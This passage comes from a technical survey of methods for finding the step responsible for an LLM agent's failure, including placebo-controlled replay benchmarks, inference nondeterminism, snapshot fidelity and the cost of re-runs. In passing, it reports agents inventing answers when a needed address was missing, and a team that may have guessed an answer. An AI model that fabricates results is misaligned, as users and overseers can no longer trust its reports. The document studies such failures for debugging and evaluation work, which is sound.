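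The agents were wrong to invent answers, but no correction to their messages could have given them the missing address, so these failures had no decisive error. The annotators still labelled an event in each, because their instructions asked for the earliest error that an agent could act on. Luan and colleagues do not report how many of the 462 WebArena-Verified failures had unreplaced placeholders. If there were many, the low recovery rate of full re-runs would partly reflect tasks that no team could have completed properly.

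### Whether the step or the advice made the difference

The guided method differed from the random-step control in two ways. It used symptoms in the trace to choose the step, and it gave specific advice, while the control only told the agent to re-check the task and correct any issue. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the two effects. Separating them would have required two more tests, one with generic advice at the suspicious step and one with specific advice at a randomly chosen step.

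In the bicycle run, the guided method might return to step 2 and warn the team that the file's dates don't match the request. If the team then succeeded, a general reminder to check the work might have been enough at step 2, and the specific warning might have worked just as well at step 5.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested different instructions on 55 wrong runs by single agents using small models. Automatic checks had flagged each run, for example because its stated total did not match the figures the agent had received. Dubey resumed each run from the last step at which the agent gathered facts, varying only the instructions, and repeated the whole test three times.

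| What the agent received after returning to the step | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only a fresh attempt | 16% |
| An instruction to re-check its work | 36% |
| The same, with the name of the failed check | 45% |
| The same, with the values that the check had found | 36% |

Advice that named the failed check almost tripled the recovery rate of a fresh attempt. This was the only one of the three gains that remained statistically significant after Dubey corrected for testing several kinds of advice. The difference between general and specific advice was nine points, or about five runs, which could be chance. More detail did not help further, even though about half of the most detailed messages contained the correct total.

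Generic advice recovered 36% of Dubey's runs, but Luan and colleagues recovered only 3.73% of theirs when they gave it at a random step. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Dubey's tasks were much easier. Still, the gap hints that the choice of step matters, since Dubey always went back to a point where the agent could gather the facts again.

There is also reason to doubt that a suspicious step usually caused the failure. Shen and colleagues had four leading language models mark the mistakes in failed coding runs, then measured the agent's chance of success before and after each marked step. For 66% of the marks, the chance did not drop. The newest models also marked mistakes in at least 80% of successful runs. A suspicious step may still be a good place to give advice, if the agent can recover from there.

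Luan and colleagues designed the guided method to supervise a team as it works, and false alarms would matter in that use. They tested it only on failed runs, and a step reached the threshold in all 536, so it is unknown how often the method would interrupt a run that was going well. An interruption could do harm because these teams so often fail to repeat a success.

A fresh attempt from the suspicious step without advice would show how much of the 20.15% comes from luck. Luan and colleagues came close to running this control in their reproduction experiment, which included 1,608 replays from the human-labelled events without advice. They report how many of those replays repeated the original failure, but not how many succeeded. Canale and Soulis later built a benchmark that makes this comparison by subtracting the success rate of a placebo re-run from that of each repair.

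## ReplayRCA: scoring a diagnosis against an unedited re-run

Canale and Soulis released the ReplayRCA benchmark in October 2026. It tests language models that diagnose another agent's failed run. The model under test, called the diagnoser, names one step and one action that the agent should have taken there. A program then replays the run to test whether that action helps.

Each run in ReplayRCA has only one worker agent, so the diagnoser never has to choose between agents, and nobody has tested whether the results carry over to teams. The benchmark is still relevant to AgenTracer and DoVer because Canale and Soulis measured how often an agent recovers without any correction, which neither the AgenTracer nor the DoVer paper did.

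### Five re-runs with the correction and five without

The diagnoser reads the worker's task, instructions and list of tools, along with the complete trace. It learns that the run failed but not why, and it does not see the correct answer. It has to reply with a step t and a replacement action a′. The program then tests the reply:

1. It restores the environment to its state just before step t.
2. It carries out a′, shows the worker the result and lets the worker finish alone. It does this five times.
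3. It does the same five times with a(t), the worker's original action. These are the placebo re-runs.

Canale and Soulis call the score causal repair:

causal repair = share of successes with a′ − share of successes with a(t)

If the worker succeeds in four of five re-runs with the replacement and in one of five without it, the causal repair is 80% − 20% = 60 percentage points. A replacement that makes success less likely gets a negative score.

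The two sets of re-runs differ in a single action, so a luckier choice later in the run is equally possible in both.

The rules also limit how much a correction can reveal to the worker. Like AgenTracer's analyser, a ReplayRCA diagnoser has information about what went wrong later in the run, but it can change only one tool call. The program deletes any written reason from that call and shortens other text, such as search queries and emails, which leaves little room for advice. The diagnoser can still do part of the worker's job, for example by issuing the correct refund itself. Limiting corrections to tool calls with little text would be hard in a team of agents, because the step most worth correcting is often a message.

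### OpsWorld and the 62 stable failures

The worker acts in OpsWorld, a simulation of an online retailer's back office. It reads policies, orders and support tickets, and can issue refunds, cancel orders, send emails and adjust stock. The tasks contain traps, such as an outdated policy stored next to the current one, or a memo that changes the promised delivery dates but has a dull title. At the hardest level, some information is in photographed forms, handwriting and QR codes.

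OpsWorld has no randomness of its own, so the program can recreate any earlier state by repeating the recorded actions. Before it changes anything, it checks that every tool result matches the recorded one exactly. Another program then compares the final state with the expected one, down to the cent for each refund. A worker would be very unlikely to pass by guessing, as the CrewAI team may have done on the question about snow in Chicago.

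Canale and Soulis wanted failures that the worker would repeat. If a worker succeeds in four of five placebo re-runs, even a perfect diagnosis can gain only 20 points. They therefore filtered the failures in stages:

| Stage | Runs left |
|---|---|
| First attempts by small models | 792 |
| The attempt ended in a clean failure | 124 |
| The same model also failed at least one of two further attempts | 78 |
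| The model succeeded in at most one of five placebo re-runs | 62 |

In the last stage, the program replayed each run from the worker's first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email. The 62 remaining failures average 66 steps. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 41 of them, Claude Haiku 5.5 produced 11, and GPT-6 Luna produced 10.

This filter removed half of the clean failures, so the results do not cover cases where a worker was unlucky. The filter is also fairly lenient. A failure with a 27.7% chance of recovery would still pass the last stage 58% of the time, because five re-runs often produce at most one success. The retained failures recovered in 3.5% of those re-runs, but this probably understates their true recovery rate, since the same re-runs decided which failures to keep.

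### Thirteen diagnoses of one failed run

Canale and Soulis had 13 models diagnose each failure. The models disagreed most about a task in which a customer, Louis Michel, asked for the compensation he was owed for late deliveries. The worker issued a series of refunds, the last at step 42, then emailed Michel at step 43 and declared the task complete at step 44. The only fault the checker found was an incomplete email.

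| Step | Replacement action | Diagnosers | Successes with it | Successes with placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a rewritten email | Grok 4.7 and six others | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 43 | Send a rewritten email | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6 Luna | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up one of the orders | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up a different order | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
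| 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose neighbouring steps, but their scores differed by 140 points. The original refund of €2.66 must have been correct, because the worker succeeded in three re-runs that kept it. Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced it with a wrong amount, and because a refund is irreversible, every re-run with that amount failed. If the score had counted only successes after the correction, this diagnosis would have received zero, the same as one that made no difference, but comparing it with the placebo shows that it did harm.

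The placebo results also show how much spontaneous recovery can vary between steps. At step 43, the placebo repeats the incomplete email, and the worker recovered only once. At step 42, the placebo repeats a correct refund and leaves the worker to write the email again, which it got right three times. If a method without a placebo had slightly reworded the reason for the refund at step 42 and re-run the worker once, it would have had roughly a 60% chance of seeing a success and blaming a correct refund.

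Five re-runs of each kind give only a rough score for a single failure. Five successes to one is just enough to be statistically significant, while three to none could easily be chance. The averages over all 62 failures are more reliable.

### Results across the 62 failures

Grok 4.7 had the highest average causal repair, at +51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. Canale and Soulis estimate that reliably separating two models 10 points apart would take about 84 failures. They also had to run the Claude models below their highest reasoning setting. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 15.2 points higher at that setting, which would have put it fourth.

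A single action could therefore rescue many of these failures, but not all. For 5 of the 62, no model achieved a repair in any re-run. Where the checker found three or more kinds of error in the final state, the average causal repair was only 13.4 points. Many of those runs probably needed more than one correction and so had no decisive error.

A correction could also work without containing the right answer. GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cannot process images, yet they scored +39.4 and +42.4 on the 33 failures from the hardest level. In 17 of those runs the worker had never opened an attachment, and making it open one often fixed the failure.

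Causal repair can also reward corrections at more than one step of the same run. In Canale and Soulis's example, a worker doesn't read the policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Their score counts both making it read the policy and correcting the refund as valid repairs, while the rule of the earliest sufficient correction would count only the repair at step 5.

To see how often the worker recovers without a correction, Canale and Soulis also replayed the original action at a random step in each run. The worker succeeded in 27.7% of these re-runs. The rate was much lower at the steps the diagnosers chose, ranging from 19% for steps in the first quarter of a run to zero for the final step, where repeating the last action ends the run in the same way.

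Canale and Soulis do not explain this gap. One likely reason is that a random step often comes before the mistake, so the worker makes the crucial decision again and may get it right. Diagnosers more often choose the mistaken action itself, and the placebo then repeats it, as with the incomplete email. Canale and Soulis describe the 27.7% as the amount the placebo removes from every score, but their table implies a deduction of only 2 to 12 points, depending on the model. That deduction still moved DeepSeek V4 Pro from fourth place by raw success rate to ninth.

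Canale and Soulis also tested whether a diagnoser could do well by always choosing the last step. Naagarajan and Streif had found that this rule matched up to 96% of the labels in some sets of failed runs. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +28.1 points when restricted to the last step but free to choose the action, compared with +45.2 without the restriction. This test differs from Naagarajan and Streif's because GPT-6.1 Sol still read the run and worked out a correction. It kept more than half of its score partly because some runs lacked only a final action. When diagnosers chose the last step without this restriction, the worker succeeded 90% of the time.

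Finally, Canale and Soulis compared causal repair with agreement on labels. For each failure, they treated the step that most of the other models had chosen as the correct label. GPT-6 Astra agreed with this label most often, in 87% of failures, but ranked eighth in causal repair. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement and causal repair was 0.43. They conclude that agreeing about where a run went wrong is different from being able to repair it.

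The correlation probably understates the connection, because the repair ranking is noisy. When Canale and Soulis split the 62 failures into random halves and ranked the models on each, the two rankings correlated at 0.47 on average. From this they estimate a reliability of 0.62 for the ranking based on all 62 failures. With that much noise, even a perfect measure of repair ability should reach a correlation of only about 0.79, the square root of 0.62. The observed 0.43 is well below that, so their conclusion still has some support, though 13 models are too few for a precise estimate. Agreement also had some value, since diagnoses that chose the most popular step had an average causal repair of 48.1 points, against 30.5 for the others.

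In a separate live test, a supervisor model could replace one irreversible action before the worker took it. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.5 points lower on this test than it had when diagnosing the same failures after they happened.

### What a missing placebo can hide

The rate of spontaneous recovery makes it possible to estimate how often a method without a placebo would blame a harmless step. Let q be the chance that a re-run succeeds when nobody has corrected anything. The scan that Zhang and colleagues use in AgenTracer re-runs the team once for each step and stops at the first success. If the first n steps are harmless and the corrections there make no difference, the chance that it stops at one of them is

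1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

DoVer counts a suspicion as validated if at least two of three re-runs succeed. For a harmless step, the chance of this is

3q²(1 − q) + q³

If the mistake in the bicycle-theft run had come at step 4, after three harmless steps, the scan would stop too early with a probability of 1 − 0.723³, or 62%, given a q of 27.7%. It would reach step 4 in only 38% of cases, and even then the corrected run could fail for another reason.

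The result is very different at other recovery rates:

| Where the rate comes from | Chance per re-run | Scan stops within three harmless steps | At least two of three re-runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canale and Soulis, random steps | 27.7% | 62% | 19% |
| Dubey, fresh attempts after returning to an earlier step | 16% | 41% | 7% |
| Luan and colleagues, full re-runs of Magentic-One | about 3% | 9% | 0.3% |

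The rate of about 3% per attempt is inferred. Luan and colleagues restarted Magentic-One up to three times after each failure and rescued 8.84% of its failed runs in total.

Requiring two successes out of three is safer than stopping at one, and at a low recovery rate it is nearly enough on its own. It protects a scan less because a scan tests so many steps. If each harmless step has even a 3% chance of meeting the requirement, a scan that has to get past 20 of them has a 46% chance of stopping at one.

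It is hard to say which rate applies to DoVer. Ma and colleagues validated 49 of the 234 suspicions they tested with Magentic-One. If every edit had been useless, a rate of 27.7% would have produced about 44 validations by luck, and a rate of 3% would have produced fewer than one. The higher rate is unlikely for their two harder sets of tasks, where only 17.6% of continuations succeeded even with an edit, but it is possible for the easier GAIA tasks, where 27.5% succeeded. The 3% could also be wrong for DoVer, because it comes from the same agent system but with a different model, other tasks and complete restarts.

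These calculations assume that every re-run is independent and has the same chance of success. In practice, some failures are easier to recover from than others. In the extreme case where 27.7% of failures always recover and the rest never do, the average is the same, but the chance of an early stop falls from 62% to 27.7% and the chance of two successes in three rises from 19% to 27.7%. DoVer's results suggest that the chance of recovery does vary in real runs. On the easier GAIA tasks, 35% of edits had two successes in three, compared with the 19% expected if every continuation had the same 27.5% chance of success. Some edits may have been much better than others, or some tasks much easier to recover on.

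An engineer therefore has to measure the recovery rate with placebo re-runs of the same system on the same kind of task, rather than take it from another study. The re-runs should preferably start from the same steps, since the worker in the email example recovered three times from one step and once from the next. A handful of re-runs can't show that the rate is low. If the true rate is 27.7%, all five placebo re-runs from a step will still fail about 20% of the time. Pooling the placebo results from many failures gives a better estimate of the average rate, but it can't identify the few failures that recover easily.

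### A stronger worker with no stable failures

Canale and Soulis hoped the benchmark could keep pace with better agents. Since a program generates the tasks, researchers could run a stronger worker on them and collect its failures instead. They tried this with Qwen 3.8 Flash, which made 210 first attempts at 70 late-delivery tasks and succeeded about 92% of the time.

Only three of the stronger worker's failures met the first requirement, that the worker fail at least two of three attempts. In the placebo re-runs, the worker succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time, so none of the three counted as stable. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had produced 21 stable failures on the first 20 of these tasks. Canale and Soulis therefore could not test whether a stronger worker's failures are harder to repair.

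The pilot is small, but it suggests a problem for replay as agents improve. If an agent usually succeeds at a task, its occasional failures are more likely to be bad luck, and a second attempt will often succeed whatever the engineer changes. If the placebo succeeds 80% of the time and a correction raises this to 100%, an engineer would need about 40 re-runs of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. One or three re-runs without a placebo would nearly always "confirm" the suspected step, even if it was harmless. For such failures, measuring how often each step goes wrong may be more useful than looking for the one step responsible this time.

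Stable failures may also return when stronger agents get harder tasks. Qwen 3.8 Flash attempted tasks that Canale and Soulis had designed to make weaker models fail. Shen and colleagues ran two agents eight times on each of 150 software repair tasks. The weaker agent failed all eight runs on 65 tasks, and the stronger agent failed all eight on 28.

Those 28 tasks would suit a method like ReplayRCA, because when the agent almost never succeeds without a correction, a success after one is convincing evidence that the correction caused it. The tasks don't help methods that only resample the agent's own choices. Shen and colleagues looked for the step where the chance of success dropped, and there is no drop to find when the agent always fails. They built their curves from tasks with two to six successes in eight attempts. The stronger agent had only 21 of those, compared with 44 for the weaker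 one.

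## AgentCE-Bench and AppWorld: measuring whether a restored run is the same run

Canale and Soulis could restore OpsWorld exactly because it has no randomness of its own. Few real systems are that easy to restore. If a team of agents resumes from a slightly different state, a changed outcome may come from that difference rather than from the engineer's correction.

Two runs of the same team can differ for four reasons even when nobody corrects anything:

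| Source of the difference | Example from the bicycle-theft run | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The web searcher happens to pick another link | Temperature 0 or a fixed random seed |
| Numerical variation at the model provider | Rounding tips a close choice between two search terms | Serving software that always adds numbers in the same order |
| Changing tools and websites | The city has moved its 2023 file since the first run | Recorded results or a private copy of the website |
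| Program state missing from the snapshot | The coder's Python session still holds data from a later step | A more complete snapshot |

Placebo re-runs account for lucky choices and rounding fairly well. Missing program state is harder to account for because it can put every re-run in a situation the original team never faced.

### Why a model at temperature 0 does not repeat itself

A language model often gives different replies to the same request, even at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to changes in how busy the provider's server is.

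The explanation starts with rounding. Computers usually store numbers with a limited number of digits, so an addition can lose some of them. With three digits, for example, 1230 + 23.4 comes out as 1250. The result can therefore depend on the order of the operations. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1.

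A language model computes each token from a huge number of such sums. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. When more users are online, the batch grows, which may change the order of the additions and slightly shift the model's scores for the possible next tokens. Users can't control who else is using the server, so the same request sent twice can produce different scores.

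Repeating the same multiplication on the same batch gives exactly the same result every time. Thinking Machines therefore reject the common explanation that ordinary text generation varies between runs because processor cores finish their work in an unpredictable order.

These shifts are tiny, so at temperature 0 they change the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. Thinking Machines asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". A similar split in an agent's reply could change which file it downloads.

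At higher temperatures, the same noise changes the probability of each token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the effect is negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The noise therefore probably affects an agent's uncertain decisions most, and engineers often want to replay those decisions. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and type of graphics cards also affect the output, and small early differences can grow in models that reason at length before answering.

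Making the order of the additions independent of the batch fixes this. When Thinking Machines did so, all 1,000 replies were identical, though a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token. They reduced this to between 1.04 and 1.17 times.

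These modes may still fail in a replay. The model produced its messages one token at a time in the original run, but a replay may have it read them in a single pass as part of the history, which can change the order of the additions again. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's scores under both conditions. With vLLM's deterministic mode, all 384 comparisons matched exactly for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 5 or 192 did for Gemma 3 4B, depending on a software setting. The paper's own serving program matched every time for both models. A mismatch often leaves the chosen token unchanged, so these figures overstate how often the text would differ.

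### Repeating requests to commercial models

People who use a company's model over the internet can't control how the server does its calculations. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, tested seven commercial models, each through two interfaces. Suzuki wrote 70 requests to judge whether a device's documents met a requirement, and sent each one unchanged five times on each of two days. All 14 combinations of model and interface gave differing replies to at least one request, and 12 changed at least one verdict. GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict within a day on 6 of the 70 requests and Claude Opus 5.5 on 11, both through their makers' own interfaces.

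Much of this may be ordinary sampling. Eight of the 14 rejected a temperature of 0, and the four that use Gemini accepted the setting but ignored it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0 and without reasoning. Its replies varied within a day for 31 requests through Anthropic's interface, but for only 2 through Amazon's. An engineer who replays a run through a different interface may therefore change more than intended, even if the model has the same name.

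Suzuki also ran the open model Gemma 4 31B on a private server, with eight requests at a time. With a setting that made the order of the additions independent of the batch, all 350 replies matched the model's replies to single requests. With the setting off and everything else unchanged, the replies to 58 of the 70 requests varied. This is strong evidence for Thinking Machines' explanation.

Commercial models can also change overnight. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts on every repeat within a day, but one or two verdicts, depending on the interface, changed on the second day. Placebo re-runs from last week are therefore a poor comparison for a correction tested today. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which compares planning methods for agents, reduces this problem by running both methods on the same day.

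Running an open model locally avoids most of these difficulties. Shah reports that a local model with a fixed seed replays exactly if it handles one request at a time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp got exact repeats of all 34 calls on a server they controlled. None of four comparable calls repeated on a hosted model at temperature 1, though the provider may have ignored the seed.

### Snapshots that leave something out

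Even with a perfectly repeatable model, a replay can mislead if the environment isn't fully restored. Suppose the coder in the bicycle run has loaded the 2023 file into a Python session. An engineer returns to step 2, puts the 2024 file on the disk and restarts the team, but the snapshot covers only files, so the session still holds the 2023 table. If the coder's next script uses that table, the team gives the wrong answer again, and the correct repair appears to have failed.

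*DeltaBox* (2026) describes this mismatch in current agent software, where a rollback can undo changes to files but leave running programs as they were. According to *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands have the opposite problem, because copying their environment discards everything in memory. A script might then look for a table that no longer exists. *Planarian* (2026) adds that a snapshot has to cover remote services, such as a database on another machine.

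An engineer might check a snapshot by restoring it several times and comparing the copies. Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed in November 2026 how this check can fail. They used AgentCE-Bench (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to need no websites or other running services. The agent fills gaps in a timetable or similar grid while obeying rules about, for example, total cost. Every tool looks up its answer in a fixed file.

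The benchmark can also make tool calls fail at random, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp set the failure rate to 5% or 20%. They replaced the language model with a simple program that has the right answers and repeats any call that fails, so neither sampling nor a model provider could affect the results. They took snapshots at 24 points, a third or two thirds of the way through different tasks, and restored each one five times. They confirmed that the restored snapshots were identical using a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents.

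The table shows at how many of the 24 points two continuations differed:

| Comparison | 5% of calls fail | 20% of calls fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two complete runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a run rebuilt by repeating its recorded steps | 0 | 0 |
| Five restored copies, compared with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a restored copy | 9 | 20 |
| Live run and a restored copy with the random generator's position | 0 | 0 |

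The copies always agreed with one another, yet most of them differed from the live run at the higher failure rate.

### The position of the random generator

A random number generator produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value, the seed. A program that restarts with the same seed gets the same sequence from the beginning. AgentCE-Bench uses the next number in the sequence to decide whether each tool call fails. The snapshot recorded the grid, the messages and the tool counters, but not how many numbers the run had already used.

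Suppose the first six numbers mean "works, works, fails, works, fails, works", and the live run has made three calls before the snapshot:

| Run | Numbers used for the next three calls | Result of those calls |
|---|---|---|
| Live run | 4th to 6th | Works, fails, works |
| Each of the five copies | 1st to 3rd | Works, works, fails |
| Copy with the saved position | 4th to 6th | Works, fails, works |

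All five copies go back to the start of the sequence, so they make the same mistake and agree perfectly. Only a comparison with a run that did not come from the snapshot can reveal the error.

The fixed seed hid the problem. In an earlier test without a fixed seed, the five copies used unrelated sequences of failures and disagreed with one another at 17 of the 24 points when the failure rate was 5%, and at 22 when it was 20%. Fixing the seed to make the replays consistent would have removed this disagreement without making the copies match the live run. The restored runs differed from the live run about as often as independent sequences of failures would have, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate at 45% of cases at the lower failure rate and 84% at the higher.

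Rebuilding a run by repeating its steps worked because each repeated tool call drew a number from the random number generator, just as in the live run. A replay that returns recorded tool results without running the tools, as SymTrace does, would probably not advance a generator inside a tool.

The final grades were the same in every comparison because the program kept retrying until it had filled the grid correctly. The replay would have looked perfect to anyone who checked only the grades. A language model might respond to a failed call by trying something else instead of retrying. In the bicycle run, an extra failed download could lead the web searcher to another page, where it would find the 2024 file. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether such differences change what a model does.

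Runs that receive the same verdict can still behave quite differently. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) repeated runs under identical conditions with agents that enter medical orders. In 38 groups of five runs, the orders differed but the verdict did not, and in 36 of those groups all five runs failed. Luan and colleagues similarly found that replays of agent teams sometimes ended in a different failure.

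### Replaying 71 failures in AppWorld

Liu and Lu studied a more realistic environment, AppWorld, in the same month. *ProST* (2025) describes it as a simulation of nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, with about 100 fictional users and 457 functions that an agent can call from its code. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored its state by copying saved database files back into place, AppWorld kept using a version in memory without any warning. They noticed only because they compared the contents. After they cleared the memory, all 25 restored copies in their test matched.

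Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, took all 71 failed runs from an older collection made with GPT-4o and executed the recorded code again, without a model. They used the recorded settings, including the seed, and then tried again while resetting the random generator before every step. A run passed only if it met the check in two separate attempts:

| What had to match the original run | Passed with the recorded settings | Passed with the generator reset before every step |
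|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

One run never finished within the time limit, so its final state is unknown.

Resetting the generator seems to fix 26 runs under the strict check but only four when printed output is ignored. The difference comes from login tokens, strings that an application issues at login and requires in later requests as proof of identity. In 25 runs, the replay printed a token with a different expiry time, and the strict check stopped there. Liu and Lu let the remaining code run. In 24 of the 25, the database and the verdict matched at the end, and the other was the run that did not finish.

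The four remaining runs printed the right output and received the right verdict but left different data behind. Liu and Lu compared the database rows to rule out a difference in file format alone, and found differences in the phone application's users and text messages, among other things.

Ignoring the printed output is reasonable when the code is fixed. It is riskier when a live agent takes over, because the agent reads that output and might react to it. But the strict check rejects many runs. With the recorded settings, all 41 runs with at most one login passed, but only 1 of the 30 with more logins did. Only 4 of the 24 runs with at least 20 steps passed. An experiment restricted to passing runs would leave out most of the long ones, where finding the responsible step is likely to be harder.

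The check itself can also introduce errors. AppWorld's grader changes which database the program reads from, so exporting the data after grading can save the wrong version. This would have lowered the number of strict passes from 68 to 58, but Liu and Lu corrected all ten cases by exporting from the original database.

### A replay that passed with the wrong login tokens

One run passed the strict check with the recorded settings even though it contained 20 logins. In the original run, every login returned the same token. The replay received 20 different tokens, but the agent's code printed only the first, so the printed output didn't show the difference. In the replay that reset the generator before every step, every login returned the same token, as in the original.

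Liu and Lu then added the same short program to the end of both replays. It logged out with the most recent token, then tried to read and change a playlist with the first one. In the replay with 20 tokens, the first token was still valid, so both requests succeeded. In the replay with one token, logging out had cancelled it, so AppWorld refused both requests.

To confirm the cause, they made both replays log out with the first token, and AppWorld rejected the later requests in both. When both logged out with a different token, AppWorld accepted the later requests, though only one of the two attempts at this comparison finished.

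Suppose an engineer's correction made an agent log out after a step. The later steps would still work in one replay and fail in the other, although both had passed the database check. The engineer could draw opposite conclusions about the correction, depending on which replay they used. Liu and Lu wrote their program to expose this difference, so the case does not show how often an ordinary correction would run into such a difference.

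Resetting the generator before every step isn't a general solution either. It matched these runs better, presumably because the original software did something similar, but in another system it could make events repeat when they should vary.

### The replay certificate

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes a failure to something in an agent's history should report a replay certificate, which is the measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a separate, unedited reference run. The reference can be the live run or one rebuilt by repeating its recorded steps. The report should also include the number of restorations that crashed or never reached the chosen point.

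They also recommend testing whether the comparison can detect errors at all. When they changed one item at a time in restored snapshots, the hash detected all 45 changes. But such a test can't detect the absence of anything the snapshot never contained, such as the generator's position, so it doesn't replace the reference run.

Even if the 24 points in AgentCE-Bench were a random sample, agreement at all of them would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 14%. Pakhomov and Nijkamp instead chose the points to cover different tasks, and they don't claim that the result extends to others.

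How closely a restored run must match the reference run depends on the claim an engineer wants to make. In exact replay, the restored run, given the same random numbers, repeats the reference run bit for bit. An engineer needs exact replay to claim how one particular run would have continued if a single action had been different and every later chance event had stayed the same, and also to join a new ending to an old beginning. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) reports that a network error interrupted one of its 192 simulations. A repeat with the same seeds differed from the part already completed, so the researchers used the whole new run instead of attaching its ending to the old one.

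For claims about the chance of success, the restored team may act differently each time, provided that over many continuations it succeeds about as often as the original team would have from that point. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend deciding in advance how large a difference is acceptable. Showing that two success rates near 50% are within 10 percentage points of each other would usually take more than 400 continuations each of the original and restored runs, even if the true rates were equal.

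### When an imperfect replay is good enough

Runs that use a hosted model usually can't be replayed exactly, but an imperfect replay can still give a sound estimate of whether a correction helps. Suppose the original team would have succeeded in 20% of continuations without the correction and 60% with it. Suppose also that the restored environment has fewer failed downloads, which raises these rates to 30% and 70%. Both rates are now too high, but the difference is still 40 points because the corrected and uncorrected runs start from the same restored state and the error affects them equally.

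The missing generator position in AgentCE-Bench would do little harm in such a comparison. A restored copy has different tool failures from the live run, but at the same rate, so the differences should average out over many re-runs. Each copy needs its own seed, because five copies with the same seed can have the same failures at the same calls, which makes them less informative than five independent re-runs.

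A matched comparison does not help when the restoration error changes the effect of the correction. In the Python session example, the team uses the old table whether or not the engineer supplies the 2024 file. Corrected and uncorrected runs both fail, so the web searcher wrongly appears innocent. More re-runs would make the wrong answer look more certain. A login token can cause the same kind of error if the correction includes a logout and the placebo does not.

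An engineer can look for such errors without paying for model calls, by replaying recorded actions as Liu and Lu did or by using a scripted agent like Pakhomov and Nijkamp's. The script should include the kind of action the correction will use, because a replay with no logout can't reveal a problem with logging out.

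## What replay costs and how the number of re-runs is cut

Checking a restored state with recorded actions takes almost no compute. Testing a correction takes more, because each new step needs at least one call to a language model. The total depends on how many steps an engineer tests, how many times they test each one, and how far each step is from the end of the run.

### The bill for a 50-step failure

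Suppose a failed run has T = 50 steps and every continuation also ends at step 50. Correcting step t means executing that step and all the later ones, or T − t + 1 steps. Correcting every step once therefore takes

50 + 49 + … + 1 = T(T + 1) / 2 = 1,275 step executions

AgenTracer's scan stops at the first success, so it needs fewer step executions when the culprit acts early. If the culprit acts at step c of a T-step run, the scan needs cT − c(c − 1)/2 step executions. For a 50-step run, that is 455 if the culprit acts at step 10 and 950 if it acts at step 25. But a single success may be luck, and guarding against that with five corrected continuations and five placebo re-runs at every step takes 12,750 step executions, ten times the 1,275 needed for one re-run from every step.

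Most of those re-runs test steps that nobody has reason to suspect. If a judge first names m suspect steps and the engineer re-runs from each one K times, the re-runs execute about m · K · (T + 1)/2 steps when the suspects are spread evenly over the run. Testing three suspects three times each takes about 230 step executions in that case, and 441 if the suspects are the first three steps. A tracer model executes no steps because it only reads the trace.

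Shapley values, which divide the blame among the steps, require the most computation. The exact calculation needs the chance of failure for every possible set of held steps, and 50 steps have about a quadrillion such sets. Shah instead adds the steps to the held set in M random orders and estimates the chance of failure at each stage from K re-runs. With s of the T steps held, the agents redraw the other T − s, so the total number of step executions is M · K · T(T + 1)/2. For 50 steps, twenty orders with five re-runs per set would take 127,500 step executions. Shah re-estimates the sets that come up in every order each time, since reusing an estimate would make the results look more certain than they are.

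To convert these counts to money, suppose the trace is 30,000 tokens long, and a replayed step reads 20,000 tokens on average and writes 500. (The average is more than half the trace because every continuation includes the last steps, which read the most, and few include the first.) In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page listed that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a step costs 16 cents for reading and 2 cents for writing.

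| Procedure | Step executions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over the trace, with a 1,000-token answer | 0 | $0.28 |
| Three suspects, three re-runs each | 230 | $41 |
| The same, with three placebos each | 459 | $83 |
| Every step, one correction | 1,275 | $230 |
| Every step, five corrections and five placebos | 12,750 | $2,295 |
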